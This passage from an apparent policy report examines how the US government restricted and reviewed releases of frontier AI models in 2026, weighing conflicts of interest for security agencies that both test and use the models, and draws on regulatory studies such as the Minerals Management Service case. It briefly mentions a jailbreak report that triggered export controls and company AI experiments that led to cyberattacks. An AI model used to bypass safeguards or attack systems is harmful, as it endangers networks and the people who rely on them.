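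The annex and the reasons for each choice would help show whether security determined the order of access, especially if officials left out a foreign Glasswing partner whose security matched that of a listed US company. Bove quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader standard than resistance to jailbreaks. The Center for American Progress strongly criticizes the administration's approach but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

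### June and July: the limited preview of GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. An anonymous source told Axios that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The request was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

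OpenAI began the preview on June 26. The Information reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview ...". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. Both accounts suggest that officials did more than receive a list of partners.

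The source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's published results partly support this account. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit development while producing about a third as much text. But Sol did not reach the "Cyber Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

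OpenAI therefore accepted part of the safety argument. It wrote that thresholds could not capture every way someone might use the model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. But it objected to making government control of access the long-term default, because that would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. CAISI had run further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

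A White House official, also unnamed, denied that there had been any approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reporting. Altman had told his staff that the government would approve customers, and Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to wait, but what had just happened to Anthropic gave it a reason to.

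There is much less evidence that the government wanted GPT-5.6 for itself. NSA officials have said they want access to all models. But CAISI, which ran the tests, has no operational use for the model, and the White House offices that made the request do not run intelligence operations. The reports do not describe any agency using GPT-5.6 in its own work during the preview. An agency that wanted a lead over others would also have had reason to extend the preview beyond 13 days.

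The list of approved customers could change this assessment, especially if it included intelligence agencies and left out companies with similar security. The dates of CAISI's tests could also change it, because if the testers finished well before July 7, officials would need another explanation for the remaining delay.

Critics mainly worried about arbitrary power. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, argued that the United States had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. That can be true even if no agency wants the model. The government's control also seems to have outlasted this release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two anonymous people told CNBC in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organizations in their early-access programs. The White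 House said that participation was voluntary.

### September and October: testing by UK AISI

On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and said that only a set of US organizations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. It is unclear whether the White House was behind both decisions.

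An unnamed senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the US should go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously kept British testers out before release. In June, Anthropic said that both the US government and UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

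The official's reason is partly about safety. If a model can find flaws in American networks, there is a case for fixing them before more people get the model. But agencies might have to run the model on those networks to find the flaws, which would be operational use as well as testing. The delay would also give US intelligence agencies a lead over foreign ones, including allies. In April, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios. Sending a model to the institute can also mean giving it to British intelligence.

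None of the reported statements suggests that UK AISI might leak or misuse a model. The official's argument was about which country should go first and would apply even to a foreign tester with perfect security, so the risk of sharing with the institute was probably not the main concern. However, the government may have had a political motive rather than an interest in using the models. Trump had said that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

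The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give models to UK AISI before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reports give no reason for the change. If US officials had only finished securing their systems against one model, they could have cleared that model and kept the rule for later ones. Dropping the rule altogether suggests that it mattered less to American security than the official had implied, or that good relations with Britain mattered more.

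The question would be easier to settle with a record of when each government received each model, logs of what US agencies did with the models while the British waited, and evidence of whether private American testers also had to wait. If those testers did not have to wait, the request was mainly about keeping the models in the country, not about letting the government finish its own tests.

Of the four decisions, this one affected safety judgments most directly because it excluded a second evaluator. UK AISI does not answer to the US government and could have caught mistakes in the US government's findings before release. Whatever its motive, the request removed that check while it applied.

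### How strong the evidence is in each case

In the table, "conflict shown" means that an official cited the government's own use of a model as a reason for the decision. "Conflict possible" means that the known facts fit an interest in such use about as well as they fit other explanations, and "conflict unlikely" means that they fit it poorly. Even in the April case, the risk of misuse alone might have justified the White House's position.

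The June case has two rows because the order hurt the government's own access, while the restoration favored it.

| Decision | Judgment | Main ground | What rests on anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to wider Mythos access, late April | Conflict shown, if the official's account is accurate | The official cited the computing capacity needed for government use | The opposition and both reasons for it; the NSA's use of Mythos. Anthropic's denial of a shortage is on the record |
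| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Conflict unlikely | The order followed a specific jailbreak report and cost parts of the NSA their access | The NSA's loss of access and the reason for it. Lutnick's letter is documented |
| Return of Mythos 5 to selected US organizations, June 26 | Conflict possible | Federal agencies and chosen US companies came first, with no published criteria | Little about the decision itself, which Lutnick's letter documents |
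| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | Conflict unlikely | CAISI ran the tests, the limits ended within two weeks, and no report describes agencies using the model in that time | Who made the request and why; the clearance; the White House's denial that it gave one |
| Request to test models before UK AISI, reported September 24 and reversed by October 11 | Conflict possible | The official argued for American priority without citing any risk from UK AISI, but politics could also explain the request | The reason for the request and the British confirmation of it. The reversal rests on the Telegraph's report |

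## Three views on who should judge release safety

In each of these decisions, the government restricted access to a model while some of its own agencies wanted to use such models. American writers on AI policy disagree about whether this needs fixing, and their proposals fall into three groups. Some want a safety judge that is separate from the agencies that use the models. Others want the security agencies to test and use new models before anyone else. The rest want the government out of release decisions, with developers and private evaluators judging safety and the state buying models like any other customer.

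Few people hold any of these positions in pure form, so the strongest case for each combines arguments from authors who disagree about other things.

### A judge that does not want the model

The first argument for separation is that any evaluator can misread a test or set a threshold badly, so someone else needs to be able to check the result. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that Executive Order 14409 leaves nobody able to do this, because the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it. Her objection would apply even to an agency with no interest in the outcome, and she does not accuse the NSA of bad faith.

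The NSA does have an interest in the outcome, since a lower threshold would give it a chance at early access to more models.

Secrecy makes this harder to correct. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the government's systems for evaluating drugs, vehicles and environmental permits all have some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. The AI order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hickok accepts that a public benchmark could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not to hide how many models the government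 has reviewed or what it decided.

More recent reporting adds to this concern. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he does not name. Trump has also chosen Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA as Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force".

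Supporters of separation want Congress to act because officials can withdraw any safeguard they adopted voluntarily. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if the 30 days run out while testers and a developer still disagree. The developer could apparently release the model anyway but might face legal and financial retaliation. The center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

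Adam Conner makes the fullest case for a statute in his article for the Center for American Progress. He argues that the steps the administration took in 2026 together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He worries about favoritism as well as mistakes. For example, a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. Conner would still let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but the government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

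If evaluators make mistakes, if some of them gain from their own verdicts and if secrecy hides both problems, then the judge should have no use for the model and should answer to someone who can reverse its decisions. The authors go different distances toward this conclusion:

- Hickok comes closest to full separation. She wants a public evaluation standard and defends the civilian testers at NIST and CAISI.
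- Conner mainly wants to limit presidential power. His statute could still leave the first decision to a president who also commands the agencies that use the models.
- Liu would bring in federally funded research centers as assessors but leave the final decision to cleared agencies. The centers she names do not depend on developers for money, but they already work under contract for the Defense Department, which is one of the main customers.

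### Security agencies first

Officials who want early access argue that the United States has little time because models are getting better at hacking, and criminals and foreign governments will soon have similar ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. He added that a country that falls behind will find it much harder to catch up. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, cite an estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones and a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months.

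With so little time, someone has to decide which systems to repair first. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that developers, who run their own early-access programs, don't see enough of the full range of threats to decide this well. The government has classified intelligence and knows which systems its agencies and critical infrastructure depend on. It is also responsible for software written specially for federal agencies, which nobody else can fix.

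VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical ability and staff to red-team the best models and deal with an encryption emergency. Such an emergency began to look possible in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. An agency without expert codebreakers would have struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

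Agencies can also learn things from using a model that they would not learn from testing it. A practice network is simpler than a military one with old equipment and undocumented connections. A team that uses the model to defend the real network learns how the model behaves there and finds flaws to fix. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that defenders benefit from access only after they have built a model into their systems and daily work. That takes time, which is an argument for starting before release.

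The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) proposes a standing process that gives federal defenders models before release or close to it. Access would begin with vetted teams, possibly at the NSA, US Cyber Command and CISA. The foundation opposes giving an unreleased model to the whole government at once because this would increase the risk of theft and slow down procurement.

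The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, considers even access just before release too late. Its paper *Under the Radar* describes "undisclosed models", which only the developer's staff can use. In early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the best public models. A foreign government that stole one could have better hacking tools than the agencies defending against it. The institute argues that offices such as the NSA and the Treasury should have the strongest cyber capabilities before those capabilities spread. One of its options is for the president to require leading companies to submit a new covered model as soon as it matches or surpasses their best existing model.

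Members of both parties support early access. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

Security agencies should get new models first if time is short, they know the threats best, and they learn by using the models. This argument supports early access more strongly than it supports control over release. Himes also wants a role for the Commerce Department, whose officials were then resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt do not ask security agencies to rule on releases, and the Foundation for American Innovation opposes strict licensing. Cairncross himself said that any regulatory regime would be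 obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). The America First Policy Institute is the most willing to let the government hold up a release. It praises the June export controls and expects officials to need such powers again.

### Private judges and a government that buys

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives the fullest argument for private judgment in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He published it on June 26, when the government had forced Fable 5 offline and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Ball takes the risk of catastrophe seriously and thinks the administration was right to want to address it. But he objects that officials had started controlling releases without knowing what a safe release would require. He argues that they will refuse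 every request for a general release until they have a standard.

Such refusals are expensive because developers recover a large share of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball also thinks delay can make models less safe in the long run, because developers improve their safeguards by seeing how large numbers of people use a model. Anthropic could have learned from the public release of Fable 5 which of its restrictions were too strict and which were necessary.

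Ball wants auditors to check whether AI developers follow their own safety plans and how they use unreleased models to build better ones. He sees three problems with giving this job to the government. First, the work needs rare experts who can earn far more in industry. Second, it needs a lot of computing power on short notice, as well as new auditing methods, which agencies are not good at inventing. Third, foreign governments are more likely to trust a private body than a government one whose politics change with each administration.

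Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects to the power that reviewing releases gives the government. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, cites China as a warning. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. A year later it extended the rules to public generative AI services, which had to pass a security assessment before launch. Over time, regulators began withholding approval until a model also fit the state's "core socialist values". Loesel expects a similar drift in the United States, where an official might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

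Ball also worries about concentrated power. If only a few groups can use the best models, they will probably be groups that are already powerful, including the federal government.

The government would still have influence as a customer. Ball suggests that it could buy models only from companies that private auditors have certified. Large businesses and insurers might also avoid uncertified developers, so a company could lose a lot of money by failing an audit even if certification were voluntary.

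If officials have no sound standard and lack the means to develop one, and if control over release invites abuse, then developers and private auditors should judge safety, and the state should use its buying power. Ball does not go that far. He would let the government license the auditors and perhaps require the largest developers to get certified. He also wants security agencies to keep testing models, although he calls the agencies "ill-suited" to the regulatory work.

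Loesel does not hold the pure position either, since he endorses voluntary testing by CAISI before release. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute may be closer to it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls the September accord between the White House and AI companies "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions open. The Foundation for American Innovation republished Ball's essay, but its own proposal for early access belongs with the case for the security agencies.

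Ball disclosed a personal interest in the subject. OpenAI was about to employ him, and he was affiliated with Fathom, an organization that promotes private verification. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, he said he would build a team at OpenAI to shape its policy on frontier AI. OpenAI would gain from faster releases, though this does not make his argument wrong.

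Even OpenAI does not ask to judge its models alone. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes strengthening CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. An OpenAI executive quoted in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* said that no single lab should make these decisions alone. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were working with officials on a repeatable release process, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

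In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University supports a bill that would require the most powerful models to be verified by licensed private bodies. CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with national security agencies and others, and a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. Hadfield prefers private verifiers to a larger CAISI because the necessary tests do not exist yet, and she expects a new industry to attract the money and talent to develop them. But the national security agencies are prospective users of the models, and they would still have some influence over the standard.

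### How each side answers the others

Supporters of separation can accept that the NSA knows the most about cyber threats. A separate judge could hear the agency's evidence, just as a court hears an expert witness without letting the expert decide the case. Supporters can also question how much of the NSA's early access would go to defense. Axios reported that in April the NSA had Mythos Preview while CISA was still waiting for it. The NSA also wants AI for intelligence work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up tasks that now take days or weeks. The stated purpose of the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* includes promoting the adoption of AI in national security systems.

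They reply to the case for private judgment that developers also have a conflict of interest. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed company experiments that led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. A rule about releases would not have prevented the attacks, because the companies had not released the models involved. But the incidents are a reason to doubt that developers can be left to judge their own precautions. The September accord would not add much outside scrutiny, since no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose penalties, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Buying power is also a weak protection for outsiders, since Hugging Face could not have protected itself by refusing to buy a model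 that its developer was still testing.

Defenders of the security agencies can argue that a separate judge would be hard to set up. It would need classified networks, cleared staff and people who can break into well-defended systems, and the government would have to hire many of these people away from the NSA or train them while models kept improving. Defenders can also point out that secret work is still subject to oversight. Himes's committee oversees the intelligence agencies, and NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said on a panel in August that people will always check the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, according to Defense One. This oversight addresses fears about surveillance better than it addresses Liu's objection, because an agency can set the threshold in the wrong place and still use the model lawfully.

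Critics of private judgment can argue that outside evaluators see only what companies choose to show them. Hadfield herself writes that the best independent evaluators depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The America First Policy Institute adds that the government cannot see what some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, are doing because they have never released a model. Private auditors also cannot be expected to know which foreign intelligence service is trying to break into which company. Ball agrees that the government has most of the knowledge about such threats.

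Those who want the government out of release decisions doubt that a separate agency would be independent enough. The president would probably appoint its leaders, and they would work for the same government that wants the models. A statute would also make the review permanent and hand it to every later administration, which is what Loesel fears most. A new regulator might not get the staff it needs, either. The Brennan Center, which supports an independent authority, reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third. Ball cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. Supporters of a statute can answer that Congress could protect the new agency's budget and leadership, though Congress would have to keep protecting them.

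They reply to the security agencies that early access does not require control over everyone else's access. The NSA could test a model, brief the developer on threats and buy the model for its own use without controlling which banks or hospitals get it. Ball thinks broad release is the only way to get the full defensive benefit, since officials cannot know in advance who will find the best uses for a model. The case for a head start is also weaker because the testing program excludes open-weight models, as Nextgov reported. If a company released an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, attackers and defenders would get it at the same time.

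### The four questions on which they part

A separate judge is worth the trouble only if people who want a model judge its safety differently from people who do not. Defenders of the security agencies can reply that professional duty keeps this effect small, or that the NSA's expertise makes up for it. Evidence that interests often distort verdicts would weaken the case for private judgment as well as for the agencies, because a developer earns money from a release and an auditor may hope that the developer will hire it again.

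*Can an outsider know enough?* If most verdicts depend on classified information, a judge without the NSA's secrets and skills, whether a civilian agency or a private auditor, would often be guessing. If the secrets matter only for narrow points, such as whether a foreign service has infiltrated a proposed partner, the NSA could answer those and leave the rest to others. Liu's proposal is a compromise. The research centers in it already have secure facilities, so they could see classified evidence without making the final decision, though they would still have ties to the Defense Department.

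Whether a government head start helps the public depends partly on how agencies use the 30 days. If they find flaws in hospital software and get them fixed, they protect patients who will never use the model, but if they keep the flaws secret to break into foreign networks, the hospitals stay exposed. The head start is also much less useful if attackers already have a similar model, and in that case it may only keep private defenders waiting. Cairncross and Ball both want defenders to have the technology quickly and at scale, but they disagree about whether the government should get it first.

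A government that can delay a model's release can offer to allow it in exchange for early access, computing capacity or better contract terms. Loesel expects officials to demand such concessions. Just Security suggests that large developers could also gain, because a partnership with the White House might protect them from smaller competitors. If such trades are common, a separate judge would help only if it could not grant favors on behalf of the agencies that want the models. Having a private body judge safety would remove one bargaining tool, but officials could still threaten developers with export controls or the loss of government contracts.

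## What studies show about regulators with competing duties

The best evidence on whether wanting access to a model changes how officials judge its safety comes from studies of officials with conflicting duties in fields other than AI. These studies cover power plants, hospitals, water utilities and offshore oil.

### Why the visible duty tends to win

Economists use a multitask model to explain the basic problem. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity.

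The worker has limited time, and only hours spent on the measured task raise her pay. The more the employer rewards that task, the more hours she takes from the other one, and with a strong enough reward she may drop the other task altogether. An employer who cares about both tasks may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even if one of them can be measured well. The employer can also split the job, paying one person a bonus for the measurable work and another a fixed wage for the rest.

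Government officials seldom earn large bonuses, but they get promotions, budgets and praise for results their superiors can see. At an agency that both reviews and uses AI models, a manager can easily report how many analysts received a new model and how soon. Averted harm is much harder to report, because an attack that never happened leaves no record and nobody can be sure it would have happened. The multitask model predicts that such an agency will give careful testing too little time and staff, even if everyone there thinks testing is important.

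This prediction is weaker where failures become public. An official may lose his job if a model he cleared for wide release causes a disaster, so he has reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker for classified use, where a failure may stay secret.

### A biased verdict in numbers

The multitask model describes how people divide their effort. A competing interest can also distort the decision itself, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

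Suppose releasing an AI model to everyone would bring the public a benefit of 10 and a harm of 8. A neutral judge approves the release because 10 is more than 8. But suppose the state also gains 6 from holding the model alone, and an interested judge gives this gain half weight, or 3. A release would end the state's advantage, so she adds 3 to the harm, compares 10 with 11 and refuses.

The same judge then considers letting a government agency use the model, which would bring a public benefit of 4 and a risk of 6. A neutral judge would refuse, but she adds 3 to the benefit, compares 7 with 6 and approves.

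| Decision | Neutral judge | Interested judge |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 against 8: approves | 10 against 8 + 3: refuses |
| Use by a government agency | 4 against 6: refuses | 4 + 3 against 6: approves |

One interest has led to both too much restriction and too much leniency toward the same model. A judge can make both errors just by counting something that a neutral judge would leave out, even if she isn't hostile to the public or careless about risk.

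The judge's bias reverses both verdicts only if she gives the state's gain a weight of more than one third. If general release had brought a benefit of 20, her bias would not have changed the verdict. An interest like this changes close decisions but not obvious ones, so a few sensible verdicts in easy cases would not show that a judge is neutral.

The example assumes that the public benefits already include any protection people get when a spy agency gets ahead of foreign hackers. The 6 is what the agency gains beyond that, such as an easier time meeting its own targets. Without this assumption, a defender of the security agencies could object that the state's gain protects everyone, so a neutral judge should count it in full. In practice, public protection and the agency's own gain are hard to separate, and an honest official could easily count the same gain twice.

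### Public facilities and public rules

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether regulators treat public bodies more gently than private firms. They expected public facilities to break rules more often, because public managers need political support to fund compliance, while firms can often pass the cost on to their customers. They also expected regulators to punish public facilities less. A fine on a public utility falls on the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and public bodies have allies who can help them get a penalty overturned. Regulators also can't realistically threaten to close some public bodies, as with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Navy.

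The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had already benefited from such allies. It resisted environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam and lost in court, but eventually won an exemption through legislation.

For the Clean Air Act, Konisky and Teodoro used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned about 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89 percent of them public. They compared public and private facilities of the same kind, adjusting for size, past violations, local income, state, year and other differences.

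| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | About 9% more often | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | About 20% more often | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
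| Financial penalty after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Public facilities broke the rules more often, although the two clean-air differences were only about one percentage point each. The evidence that regulators went easier on them is weaker, since only one of the three penalty results is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their records cover nearly every facility of these kinds, so even the less certain differences describe what really happened. Chance could still be the reason for a small gap, even if the records describe it accurately. When they extended the clean-air violation analysis to all kinds of large facilities, the public-private difference was no longer statistically significant.

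The penalty results matter most for AI because they measure how the regulator behaves, whereas more frequent violations could simply mean that public hospitals are short of money. Most of the public facilities were local, so the study is better evidence about how officials oversee town waterworks than about how one federal agency oversees another.

### What went wrong at the Minerals Management Service

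The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) is the best-known recent example of a regulator criticized for having too many jobs. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982, after the US Geological Survey failed to collect several hundred million dollars a year in oil and gas revenue. MMS collected that revenue, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies and regulated the safety of their drilling.

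In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Within weeks, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced he would break up the Minerals Management Service because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission for similar reasons in the 1970s.

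Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, doubts that these competing duties explain the failure. In his doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), he first checked whether regulators with other major duties perform worse in general. He combined the scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 federal programs between 2002 and 2008 into a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies. The 38 agencies that mixed regulation with other work averaged 47.9, compared with 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that did no regulation. Mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower when he compared agencies within the same department.

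This supports the usual view that mixing duties is harmful. But the mixed agencies in Carrigan's data did about equally badly at both jobs, averaging 49.0 for their regulatory programs and 48.2 for the rest, whereas critics of MMS thought such an agency neglects safety in order to succeed at its other job. Confusion may be one reason for the poor results, since 29 percent of staff at the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere.

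The scores have serious limits. The Cato Institute notes in a review of Carrigan's later book that the executive branch was grading its own programs. The scores measured whether programs met their stated goals, so they could miss harms that nobody had thought to track. Agencies with mixed duties may also have harder work, in which case splitting them up would not raise their scores.

Carrigan found little sign that MMS was reluctant to slow down drilling because it earned money from oil, as critics had argued. The revenue staff were based mainly in Colorado and worked separately from the offshore division, with different computer systems. Revenue auditors even had trouble getting production data from their offshore colleagues. The offshore division could keep some rental income, but Congress fixed the amount in advance. The rent also came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so approving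 more wells would, if anything, have reduced that income.

The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious because the same division handled both. Some MMS scientists said managers routinely overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. Carrigan accepts that this arrangement made conflict possible, but he argues that politics determined which duty took priority. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and the public increasingly favored more drilling. A 2006 law required MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. A regulator with no other duties would have faced the same pressure, and politicians might have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted.

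Offshore spills were at historic lows until MMS's final year, but Carrigan does not argue that the agency regulated well. He points out that a good record can hide the risk of a rare disaster. This is the same measurement problem as in the multitask model. For decades, people could count the barrels produced but not the blowouts that stricter rules would have prevented.

Carrigan's argument is also more compatible with separating duties than it first seems. The revenue conflict did little damage because MMS had kept its revenue staff apart from its regulators. Where it had no such division, the agency gave way to political demands. A separate safety agency might also have given way, but it would have had no leases to sell. Carrigan concedes that separation could help if it protected officials from pressure.

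Splitting duties between agencies reduces cooperation. In *Structured to Fail?*, the 2017 book based on his dissertation, Carrigan draws on a standard result in economics that tasks belong together when doing one helps with the other, even if their goals conflict. Before 1982, two agencies split the management of offshore oil, and they sometimes duplicated each other's work and sometimes overlooked things.

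### What became of its successors

The break-up took until October 2011. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over collecting money, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety.

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order reuniting the offshore leasing and safety bureaus as a new bureau (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves the revenue office independent to avoid conflicts of interest. Carrigan's evidence suggests that the separation the department ended, between leasing and safety, mattered more for safety than the one it kept. The department also accepted his point about cooperation, citing duplicated leadership and the burden of coordinating two bureaus in the order.

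The department justifies the merger partly by arguing that companies' operational failures, not the structure of MMS, caused the 2010 disaster. This argument is weak because a safety regulator exists to catch companies' failures. NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the merger, reports in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the independent commission that investigated the spill found that combining leasing and safety had created dangerous conflicts of interest.

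Three Democrats in Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether the department is "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. Their letter also objects to a proposal to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office.

The new bureau published a proposed notice for the first offshore sale of critical mineral leases within a week of its creation (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). In August, the department proposed easing the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). Both steps fit the administration's energy policy and might have happened without the merger. It is too early to know whether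 safety has suffered, since the bureau's director has nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on inspections.

Whatever the outcome, one secretary's order can undo a separation made by another. Salazar issued an order separating leasing from safety, and Burgum issued one reuniting them less than 15 years later.

### How far this carries over to AI

Konisky and Teodoro's results are relevant to whether officials would be too lenient with government users. If regulators hesitate to fine a public power plant, officials may also hesitate to deny an intelligence agency access to a model. The effect could be stronger with AI because the EPA at least had written limits to enforce, while the June 2026 order on frontier models sets no safety standard. However, the penalty results are mixed, and an intelligence agency with a strong security record may deserve easier terms than a town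 water utility.

Neither Carrigan nor Konisky and Teodoro tested whether regulators were too restrictive. MMS gained when oil companies drilled more, so it had an incentive to be lenient but none to keep oil from others. An intelligence agency, however, may benefit from having a model that others lack. The best evidence of bias toward restriction in AI is still the dispute over expanding access to Mythos, and that evidence depends on an anonymous official's account.

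Carrigan's work supports both sides of the argument about who should judge AI models. Testing a model's hacking ability and using it to hack require many of the same skills, so separating the two jobs could make the tests worse. But the example of the revenue staff at the Minerals Management Service shows that an agency can keep conflicting duties apart internally if it accepts some loss of cooperation. His account of political pressure is less encouraging for supporters of a separate judge, because a civilian tester will also feel that pressure if a president wants the military to have a model quickly.

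### Data that could settle the question

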